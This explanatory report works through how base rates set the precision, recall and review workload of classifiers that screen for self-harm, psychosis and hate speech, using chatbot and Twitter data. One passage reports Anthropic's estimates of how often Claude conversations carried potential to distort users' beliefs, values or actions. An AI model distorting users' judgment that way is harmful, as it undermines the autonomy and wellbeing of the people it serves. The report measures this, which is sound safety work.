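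The evidence on how honestly people report is mixed. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) concluded that abuse reports on question-and-answer sites were very likely to be valid, partly because the number of reports a user filed correlated with the number upheld (0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers). These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since the correlation would also be perfect if exactly half of each user's reports were wrong. Other research describes many reasons people report harmless posts. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) lists political objections, personal vendettas and groups that coordinate to get a post punished, and *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) mentions gamers who report teammates they blame for losing.

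The volume of reports is also a problem. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* (2026) lists 9.97 million reports in 2025, all from about 3% of the social network's users. Nearly 2 million were about harassment, and most of those were in a residual category where the behaviour was often rude but didn't break a rule. Only 5,500 reports were about self-harm, or about four for every million of the 1.41 billion posts users wrote that year. This rate isn't the base rate of self-harm content, because most people who see a worrying post don't report it.

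Recall is harder to judge, because a fast classifier can remove harmful content before users have a chance to report it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. Users reported at most 8% before Meta removed them, but they might have reported many of the others if the advertisements had stayed up. In the 2015 study, where users did much of the monitoring, they reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes.

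User reports depend on somebody other than the author seeing the text. A conversation with a chatbot normally has no other readers, and a person planning suicide or an attack has little reason to report their own messages. For chatbot makers, user reports are therefore hardly an alternative to a classifier, which instead has to outperform a cheap keyword list.

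## The same classifier at different base rates

The example screen has a precision of 7.4% in traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful. On a crisis charity's chat service, where perhaps one message in twenty expresses suicidal intent, most of the same screen's flags would be correct at the same threshold. In a chatbot that helps people with spreadsheets, almost all its flags would be false positives. Precision depends only on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, so a company that knows all three for a stream of messages can calculate the screen's precision there.

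### The formula and its odds form

Take N messages, of which a share π are harmful. The screen flags a share of the πN harmful messages equal to its recall, and a share of the (1 − π)N harmless ones equal to its false positive rate:

- true flags = recall × πN
- false flags = false positive rate × (1 − π)N

Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N and leaves

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

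For the example screen, precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts P(flagged | harmful) into P(harmful | flagged).

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a base rate of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives

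odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × recall / false positive rate

The fraction π / (1 − π) depends on the traffic and gives the odds that a message is harmful before screening, which are 1 to 999 in the example. Recall divided by the false positive rate, which doctors call the likelihood ratio, describes the screen at its threshold. For the example screen it is 80% / 1%, or 80. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, raising them to 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12.5.

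### One threshold at five base rates

Here is the same threshold, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied to a million messages at five base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful messages | True flags | False flags | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 80.8% | 16 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% | 45 |
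| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 74 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 79 |

A developer who tests the screen on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages sees 98.8% precision. Reviewers who later receive flags from the same classifier may see 7.4% or 0.8%. False flags stay close to 10,000 in the lower rows because almost all of the traffic is harmless, while true flags fall tenfold from one row to the next. Half the flags are right when the base rate is one in 81, about 1.2%.

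*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* plots precision against base rate for a classifier with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The example screen has the same rates at its second-strictest threshold, where its precision is 37.5% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Better recall raises precision only slightly when harm is rare. If the example screen caught all 1,000 harmful messages and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, its precision would rise from 7.4% to only 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate and leaving recall at 80% would raise it to 13.8%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a similar case with one positive for every 100 negatives. Half the flags from a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in that case, which the paper describes as inadequate for network security or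 for detecting very rare diseases.

Security researchers had met the problem earlier. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied software that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it suspects a break-in. Axelsson's example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that flagged all 20 records would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged only 70% of them at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson compared this requirement with three published studies and found that several detectors had false positive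 rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

### The whole curve moves

The same calculation applies at every threshold, so a change in the base rate changes the whole precision-recall curve. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, wrote that this seemed not to be well known, and checked it in a small experiment with artificial data and a simple classifier. One test set had 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and another had 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. Williams recalculated the precision at each level of recall on the balanced set's curve using the second set's ratio, and the result closely matched the curve measured on the second set.

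Applied to the example screen's five thresholds, the formula gives these precisions:

| Recall | False positive rate | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 99.95% | 95.3% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 85.8% | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 1% | 98.8% | 44.7% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 10% | 90.5% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
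| Average precision | | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

On balanced data the curve is almost flat until recall passes 80%. It doesn't show the steep fall between 60% and 80% recall seen in the example traffic, so a reader could conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

Changing the base rate does not change which of two classifiers has higher precision at a given recall. If a second classifier has a lower false positive rate than this one at 60% recall, its precision at that recall is higher at every base rate.

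Changing the share of harmful examples in the *training* data has a different effect. In theory, Williams explains, it adds the same constant to the log odds that a classifier assigns to every message, so the order of the messages and the curve stay the same. But a fixed threshold such as 0.5 will flag a different set of messages after retraining, so the company has to set it again.

### A disease that affects one person in 10,000

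OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a medical comparison to explain why its detection systems must tolerate some false positives. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of one million, 100 people are sick. The test would flag 99 of them, along with 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of the people it flags would be sick.

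| Accuracy of the test | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |

The comparison is correct, and "may" is more cautious than it needs to be. Any test of this kind that is less than 99.99% accurate flags more healthy people than sick ones, because its error rate is higher than the disease's base rate. Axelsson had introduced the problem with the same disease and 99% test, and remarked that the answer "often surprises people, ourselves included".

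OpenAI estimates that the same share of ChatGPT messages, one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are five times as common, at 0.05% of messages. At that base rate, a test that is 99% accurate has a precision of 4.7%, and one that is 99.9% accurate has a precision of 33%.

### How rare harm is in chatbot traffic

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimates were 0.07% of users for possible psychosis or mania, and 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would double-count them. OpenAI calls these initial estimates that may change materially, and notes that small differences in measurement have a large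 effect when events are this rare.

Anthropic studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions so much that their own judgment was compromised. A filter removed purely technical conversations, and a Claude model rated the rest. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. These ratings measure the potential for harm, since Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the users afterwards.

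Specialised products have higher rates. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1.0%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.2%.

The definition of a positive can affect the base rate more than the product the text comes from. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. When they required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of the conversations qualified. When any mental health content counted, 4.90% qualified, about 23 times as many.

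The last column below shows the precision the example screen would have at each base rate if it kept its 80% recall and 1% false positive rate.

| Source and date | What counts as positive | Unit | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | User, per week | 0.15% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Message | 0.05% | 3.8% |
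| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | User, per week | 0.07% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Severe potential for distorted beliefs | Conversation | 0.08% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Severe potential for distorted actions | Conversation | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| Stamatis and colleagues, late 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury | Conversation, mental health app | 1.0% | 44.7% |
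| McBain and colleagues, August 2026 | Explicit help-seeking for a psychological problem | Conversation | 0.21% | 14.4% |
| McBain and colleagues, August 2026 | Any mental health content | Conversation | 4.90% | 80.5% |

For the general-purpose chatbots, every estimate of serious harm or crisis is below 0.2%, and at least 89% of the example screen's flags would be wrong. The last two rows cover all talk about mental health, most of which is probably not an emergency.

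Base rates also change over time. Anthropic found that moderate or severe potential for these distortions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which Claude's users had left feedback. If a classifier for such conversations had kept the same error rates, its precision would have risen over that year.

### Users, conversations or messages

OpenAI's base rate for possible psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message, because one message is enough to count a user as positive, and most of that user's other messages are probably ordinary. For suicide, the user rate is three times the message rate, even though the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent and the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap would be wider if both figures used the same definition.

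Similarly, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found only 69 messages that expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, although many of the study's participants had discussed harming themselves or others.

A count of users also depends on the period, since more people will have at least one bad week in a year than in any given week. Converting one unit into another requires information that companies rarely publish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used OpenAI's weekly user percentage to estimate a number of conversations, with the caveats that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once.

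Screening users instead of messages can raise the base rate, which would improve precision if the error rates stayed the same, but they change with the unit too. Suppose the million messages come from 100,000 users who send ten each, and the 1,000 harmful messages come from 1,000 different people. The base rate is 0.1% per message and 1% per user. If a screen flagged 80% of harmful users and 1% of harmless ones, its precision would be 44.7%.

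If the company instead keeps its message screen and flags any user with at least one flagged message, the false positive rate per user is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming errors fall at random. The company flags about 817 of the 1,000 harmful users and 9,466 harmless ones, so its precision is 7.9%, only slightly above the 7.4% per message. If the harmful messages came from only 200 people, five from each, the company would flag nearly all 200, but precision per user would be 2.1%.

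A classifier that reads a user's messages together could do better than this, because it could use the context instead of accumulating errors across separate messages. Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may therefore miss patterns that develop over time. Axelsson left open how much data an intrusion detector should examine before anyone can say it has missed an attack.

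OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A screen with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate per user would flag 1.08 million of them and about 9 million other people.

### When the error rates move with the traffic

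All of these calculations change the base rate and hold recall and the false positive rate fixed. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* makes the same assumption. It is reasonable because recall is calculated only from harmful messages and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so deleting nine tenths of the harmful messages at random leaves both the same on average. Williams's two test sets differed in just this way.

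Real streams of text rarely differ only in their share of harmful text. A chat channel for gamers probably has more real threats than a recipe site, but also many more jokes about killing people. In Anthropic's data, the rate of potentially disempowering conversations was close to zero for software development and about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. At 9.5%, the formula gives the example screen a precision of 89%. That is probably too high, because harmless conversations about a break-up resemble harmful ones more than requests to fix code do.

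The false positive rate can depend heavily on the mix of harmless text. Suppose that 4% of the harmless messages in the company's test set are crude, such as friends swearing at each other or violent song lyrics. The screen flags 13% of these and 0.5% of the other harmless messages, so its overall false positive rate is 1%. If crude messages make up 20% of the harmless ones in real traffic, and the screen flags each kind at the same rate as before, its false positive rate there is 3%.

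| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crude share of harmless messages | 4% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 7.4% | 2.6% |

The base rate is the same in both columns, and the screen flags each kind of message at the same rate as before. The formula is still correct, but a company that used the 1% false positive rate from its test set would expect about 10,800 flags per million messages and receive about 30,800. The error can also go the other way. If the real traffic contained no crude messages, the false positive rate would be 0.5% and precision 13.8%. Many test sets deliberately include difficult harmless messages, which can make a screen look worse than it will be in use.

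When harm is rare, almost all flagged messages are false positives, so the share of traffic that a screen flags is close to its false positive rate. Comparing the two rates is a quick way to check whether a test result carries over to other traffic. Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge read the same text as the clinicians in a sample of 600 conversations. The judge flagged all six positive conversations and five of the other 594, a precision of 54.5%. It flagged 1.8% of this sample and 2.4% of the 20,000 conversations from which the sample came, a difference that chance could easily explain. At a base rate of 0.05%, the same judge would have a precision of about 5.6%.

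The figures from McBain and colleagues are less consistent with each other. On a validation sample of 370 conversations, their classifier had 87% recall, a 5% false positive rate and 67% precision, which implies that about a tenth of the sample concerned mental health. If the 5% rate held for the full collection, false positives alone could account for almost all of the 4.90% labelled as mental health content. Either the false positive rate was lower in the full collection, or very few of the flagged conversations concerned mental health, or the validation used a different cut-off.

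Axelsson suspected a related problem in a large test of intrusion detectors funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors caught far fewer attacks when the kind of attack was new to them, but their false positive rates didn't rise. Axelsson attributed the steady false positive rates to the test's design. The testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but kept the same kind of harmless background traffic, so the test didn't show how the detectors would handle unfamiliar harmless activity.

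Detection dropped because recall also varies with the kind of harmful items being screened. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". The app's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A broader policy can lower recall too, since it adds milder cases that a classifier tends to score lower. A fall in recall is much harder to notice than a rise in false positives. If the example screen's recall dropped from 80% to 40%, flags would fall only from 10,790 to 10,390.

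## What a recall target costs in precision and review work

A team that screens for suicidal intent or threats usually worries most about missed cases, so it may start from a recall target, such as catching 80% of harmful messages. The target also determines precision and how many messages reviewers must read, because all three depend on the same threshold. In the running example, the screen flags 10,790 of every million messages at 80% recall and about 100,850 at 95%.

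### From a target to a pile of messages

To set a threshold for 80% recall, the company starts with messages that people have already labelled. Suppose 200 of them are harmful. The company sorts these from highest score to lowest and sets the threshold at the score of the 160th, because 160 is 80% of 200. It then runs the classifier on labelled harmless messages and measures the share that score at or above the threshold. This share is the false positive rate, which is 1% in the running example.

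The company also needs the base rate of its real traffic, which is 0.1% here. The formula from the previous section then gives the same 7.4% precision as before.

Reviewers read 13.5 messages (1 divided by the precision) for each harmful one they find. At 100 messages an hour, a rate researchers have used for people who moderate tweets, one person would need 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to review the 10,790 flagged messages.

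The reading per case also has a formula of its own:

reviews per case = 1 + (false positive rate / recall) × (1 − π) / π

The 1 stands for the harmful message, and the rest of the formula gives the number of harmless messages that reviewers read for each harmful one. When harm is rare, (1 − π) / π is close to 1/π, so reviewers read almost ten times as many messages per case if the base rate is ten times lower. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same threshold requires 126 reviews per case.

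Some classifiers can't hit a recall target exactly. If 144 of the 200 harmful messages score above 0.9 and the next 30 all score exactly 0.9, no threshold gives a recall between 72% and 87%. A company that wants 80% must either accept the extra flags or flag a random part of the tied messages. Checking whether the screen still reaches 80% in live traffic is a separate and harder job.

### Working back from a wanted precision

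The calculation also runs in the other direction. Suppose the company wants a precision p as well as a certain recall. Rearranging the odds formula gives the highest false positive rate it can afford:

false positive rate ≤ recall × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

To reach 50% precision with 80% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the screen can flag at most 0.8 × 1/999 × 1, or about 0.08%, of harmless messages. That is about one in 1,250. The example classifier flags one in 100 at that recall, about 12.5 times the limit.

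This table gives the limit at 80% recall for other combinations.

| Wanted precision | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 0.72% | 0.072% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| 50% | 0.81% | 0.080% | 0.0080% |
| 90% | 0.090% | 0.0089% | 0.00089% |

Raising precision from 50% to 90% requires cutting the false positive rate to one ninth. Axelsson's requirement for intrusion detectors comes from the same calculation, with 100% recall and a precision of two thirds.

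Sometimes no threshold meets both a precision target and a recall target. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) trained a hate speech classifier on Nigerian tweets and tested it on a random sample of 30,000. They found no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. Part of the reason is that only 0.16% of the tweets were hateful, so 50% precision at 50% recall requires a false positive rate of at most 0.08%. Another 1.6% of the tweets were offensive without being hateful, such as personal insults unrelated to the target's identity. Flagging one in twenty of those would reach that limit, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the other 98%.

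*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public hate speech classifiers on random tweets from eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. As in the first study, no threshold gave more than 50% for both precision and recall in any language or country. Offensive but not hateful tweets again seem to be a cause, since on average they made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000. A company that can't meet both its precision and recall targets has to lower one of them, improve the classifier or change the policy so that offensive posts count as positives too.

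### The next case costs more than the average case

At 80% recall, reviewers in the running example read 13.5 messages per harmful one. At 95%, they read 106. Raising the target from 80% to 95% takes about 600 reviews for each additional harmful message found. The 106 is lower because it is an average that includes the easy cases, which reviewers were already finding at 80% recall.

The marginal cost is the number of extra flags divided by the number of extra harmful messages among them.

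| Change in recall | Extra flags | Extra harmful messages | Reviews per extra case | Average reviews per case at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% to 60% | 999 | 200 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 60% to 80% | 9,191 | 200 | 46 | 13.5 |
| 80% to 95% | 90,060 | 150 | 600 | 106 |
| 95% to 100% | 899,150 | 50 | 17,983 | 1,000 |

In the last row, reviewers find one harmful message in about 18,000, whereas random sampling of all traffic would find one in 1,000. The classifier scores nearly all harmful messages above the 95% threshold, so they are rarer among the remaining messages than in the traffic as a whole.

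The marginal cost has almost the same formula as the average one, with changes in place of totals:

reviews per extra case = 1 + (change in false positive rate / change in recall) × (1 − π) / π

Raising recall from 60% to 80% raises the false positive rate by 0.9 percentage points, so each additional case found requires 1 + (0.9/20) × 999, or about 46, reviews. That figure is an average over the step. Messages scoring just below the threshold for 60% recall probably require far fewer than 46 reviews per case, and those just above the threshold for 80% recall far more.

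Real traffic shows the same rise. In the Nigerian sample, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones, and that reading 10% would catch 76%. They call this the cost-recall tradeoff. With some 920,000 tweets a day, 0.16% of them hateful, their percentages translate into these daily numbers:

| Share of tweets read | Tweets read | Hateful tweets found | Average reviews per case |
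|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 883 | 10 |
| 10% | 92,000 | 1,119 | 82 |

The second row adds 82,800 readings and finds about 236 more hateful tweets, or roughly 350 readings for each. That last figure is very uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, and the 16 points of extra recall come from about eight of them. A few different tweets in the sample could have halved or doubled the number of readings per additional hateful tweet, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

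Tonneau and colleagues found that, in most of the languages and countries in *HateDay*, reading 1% of a day's tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate, and that catching more than 80% would require reading at least 10%. At their average base rate of 0.7%, reviewers would read about four to seven tweets for each hateful one they caught in the first 1%, and about 21 to 32 for each additional one in the next 9%. Ten per cent of a day's tweets is 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

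Simulations of a different task show a similar leveling off. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system that decides clear cases automatically and sends those between a lower and an upper threshold to people. Allowing more human review raised the best combined score for precision and recall, but the gains shrank beyond a moderate amount of review under all three simulated score distributions.

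The shape of the curve matters more to a staffing decision than any single point on it. In the running example, the reviewers added to raise recall from 80% to 95% would each find one harmful message in every 600 they read, or one every six hours at 100 messages an hour.

### Three ways to fix a threshold

A company can set its threshold by asking for a certain recall, by asking for a certain precision, or by deciding how many flags its staff can read. One threshold has one recall, one precision and one number of flags, so whichever of these the company sets, the other two follow. Two facts tie them together. The classifier's curve gives the precision at each level of recall, and counting the true flags in two ways gives

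precision × flags = recall × number of harmful messages

At 80% recall in the running example, both sides equal 800.

To apply a precision target, the company looks for the lowest threshold that still meets it, since a lower threshold catches more. *SIRF* (2026), a paper on a model for controlling risky content in industry, defines its main measure as the recall at the smallest threshold where precision reaches the target P. Specifying the smallest threshold matters because precision can fall below the target and then recover as the threshold drops. In the earlier list of ten messages, precision is 50% after six flags, 42.9% after seven and 50% again after eight. With a 50% target, a search that started at the highest threshold and stopped at the first failure would settle for six flags and 75% recall, while the *SIRF* definition gives eight flags and 100% recall.

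A precision target is also easier to meet when the base rate is higher. The main test set for *SIRF* is a sample of 1,000 items from production, and 596 of them belong to the "Black" class, which groups 23 kinds of violation. Flagging items at random on this set would be right 59.6% of the time, so a 60% target would be almost trivial to meet. In the running example, meeting the same target would mean losing more than half of the recall.

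If reviewers can read 5,000 messages, the company gives them the 5,000 with the highest scores, and the threshold is the lowest score in that group. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which covers human review of an AI system's answers, points out that only the order of the scores matters under a fixed capacity, as it does for the precision-recall curve. If several items tie for the last places, the paper chooses among them at random.

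A review budget counted in messages can understate the work, because reading one message may involve reading others. *CST* (2026) describes a tool for finding dangerous messages in web discussions. Reviewers open a limited number of discussions and read a limited number of messages from each. The paper counts messages and, separately, characters, including those in the title and the post being answered. It measures recall against every dangerous message in the test data, including those in discussions that reviewers never opened. Leaving those out would make recall look better the fewer discussions reviewers opened.

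Here is how the example classifier would do under each kind of rule, at the usual base rate and at double that rate. Most of the values for the precision target and the budget fall between two of the five known thresholds, so they come from mixing those two, as Davis and Goadrich do.

| Rule | Base rate | Recall | Precision | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 80% | 0.1% | 80% | 7.4% | 10,790 |
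| Recall of 80% | 0.2% | 80% | 13.8% | 11,580 |
| Precision of 50% | 0.1% | 47% | 50% | 930 |
| Precision of 50% | 0.2% | 60% | 50% | 2,420 |
| 5,000 flags | 0.1% | 67% | 13.5% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 flags | 0.2% | 66% | 26.4% | 5,000 |

When harm becomes more common, a company with a recall target can leave the threshold alone, and reviewers get slightly more flags, a larger share of them correct. With a precision target, it can lower the threshold, which more than doubles the number of flags. With a fixed review budget, the number of flags stays the same, and reviewers find more harmful messages among them. But a fixed budget catches a smaller share of the harmful messages when traffic grows. If traffic doubled to two million messages with the same share of harm, 5,000 flags would catch only 62% of the harmful ones.

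A company can check a review budget or a precision target much more easily than a recall target. It knows how many flags its reviewers have read, and it can calculate the precision of those flags from their decisions. Recall also depends on the harmful text the classifier missed, which those reviewers don't see. A company that promises 80% recall may therefore be working to a fixed review budget in practice, with a threshold chosen long ago to suit the size of its team.

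### A day of Twitter

The Twitter audit mentioned earlier for its search for violent phrases is also the fullest public test of what a review budget can achieve. It used 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022. For each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, it sampled 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in roughly the first ten minutes). Three native speakers judged every tweet against Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement was only moderate, so a fair number of the borderline labels could have gone the other way.

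An average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful. *HateDay* had reported an average of 0.7% for random tweets from the same day, but it used a broader definition and included four country samples in its average. The definition had a large effect on the German figure, which was 1.0% in *HateDay* and 0.25% in the audit. Attacks on political groups made up as much as two thirds of German hate in *HateDay*, but the audit excluded them because Twitter's policy covered groups such as races, religions and genders, not political groups.

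The researchers then tested widely downloaded public classifiers and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, without further training. Perspective API had the highest average precision in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Base rate | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
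| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |

Average precision depends on the base rate, but French and Turkish have similar base rates, so the base rate can't explain the gap between their scores. The French score is about 50 times what random flagging would give, and the Turkish score is about four times. Perspective API didn't officially support Turkish, according to *HateDay*. That lack of support probably accounts for much of the difference. The Portuguese score is the highest relative to its base rate, though it rests on 32 tweets.

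The audit also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked it to answer 1 or 0. These binary answers give only one operating point per language, so the simulation of review teams used the classifiers that output scores.

None of these classifiers could safely remove tweets without a person checking. Their average precision understates how useful their rankings were, since half of the hateful tweets ranked within the top 3.2% of scores in their language.

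That figure gives a rough estimate of precision. At the average base rate, a million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones. A team that read the top 3.2% would read 32,000 tweets and find about half of the hateful ones, or 1,450. Its precision would be about 4.5%, or one hateful tweet for every 22 read, and the lift would be 0.5 / 0.032, or nearly 16. This estimate combines a typical rank with an average base rate across languages that differ widely in both, so it doesn't describe any actual language. Precision would probably be well above 4.5% for French and well below it for Turkish.

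The example classifier is a much stronger screen than these, with a lift of 74 at 80% recall. But a lift of 16 still cuts the number of tweets people must read to find each hateful one from about 345 to 22. The researchers conclude that classifiers too weak to decide cases can still rank them well enough for people to make the decisions.

### How much of it a team can read

To find out how far such a ranking would get with real teams, the researchers simulated them. They took the number of moderators that the company, by then called X, had reported for each language in late 2023, and assigned 31% of them to hate speech, because 31% of manual moderation decisions in 2024 concerned it. The number of tweets a team can cover in a day is

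moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours reads 800 a day. Since three people read every tweet, that amounts to about 267 reviewed tweets per moderator. The simulated teams reviewed tweets in order of hatefulness score multiplied by the logarithm of 1 plus early engagement, which moved popular tweets up the list.

Under the reported staffing, promptly removing hateful tweets would have prevented an estimated 24.5% of the engagement with them, averaged across the six languages with reported numbers. The reductions were substantial in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. In a separate calculation that weighted all hateful tweets equally, the share the teams would have reached ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

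Spanish had the second-best average precision in the table but the worst recall in the simulation, while German had the best recall despite a far weaker classifier. Under a fixed budget, recall depends on how many people review each language as well as on how well the classifier ranks the texts, and Spanish had too few reviewers.

In the simulation, reaching 80% recall with three reviewers per tweet would take an estimated 26,654 moderator positions across the eight languages. At 267 tweets each, the moderators would cover about 7.1 million of the roughly 98 million tweets a day. They would find about 180,000 of the 225,000 hateful ones, a precision of about 2.5%, or one hateful tweet for every 39 reviewed. Since three people read each tweet, that makes nearly 120 readings per hateful tweet found. With one reviewer per tweet, the number of positions falls to 8,885, but more decisions on borderline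 tweets would be wrong.

Wages for the larger team would come to 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would instead cost 7.9%, because engagement is uneven. Two thirds of hateful tweets had received no response after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% had received 80% of the engagement. A team can therefore miss most hateful tweets and still prevent most of the engagement, so recall weighted by engagement is a cheaper target than recall per tweet.

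German is an exception, because preventing 80% of the engagement would cost $20.7 million a year, while reaching 80% of the tweets would cost only $13.6 million. The two estimates come from different samples, and a few popular German tweets with low hatefulness scores would be enough to reverse the order.

The researchers argue from these costs, and from how little Twitter removed, that hate persists because of how platforms allocate their resources and not because of technical limits. Five months after the tweets appeared, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online, whereas more than half of the scams and half of the adult content were gone. The comparison with regulatory fines supports this argument for the languages in which detection works. Moderating all English tweets to the 80% engagement target would cost 1.3% of revenue, against a maximum fine of 10% under the United Kingdom's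 Online Safety Act. For all eight languages, the cost of 7.9% exceeds the 6% maximum under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Technical limits do matter in Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers rank worst and to which the researchers mainly attribute that total.

The simulation makes some generous assumptions. It ranks tweets partly by engagement in the first ten minutes and measures success by that same engagement, as a stand-in for later engagement. If early popularity predicts later popularity only loosely, the real savings would be smaller. The costs include wages but not management, training or equipment. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only text, that one day may not represent others, and that moderators might reach a tweet later than the simulation assumes.

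Other assumptions probably make the results too pessimistic. Platforms have private classifiers, user histories and user reports, none of which the researchers could use. Training on local data can also help. On the random sample of Nigerian tweets, Perspective API had an average precision of 0.04, while the best classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues trained on Nigerian tweets reached 0.34.

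## Measuring precision and recall when harmful text is rare

A recall target is useful only if the company can tell whether its classifier meets it. The worked example assumes there are 1,000 harmful messages, but on a real service nobody knows the number. The company has to estimate it from samples that people have read and labelled, and a sample that works for estimating precision usually doesn't help with estimating recall.

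### One sample for precision, another for recall

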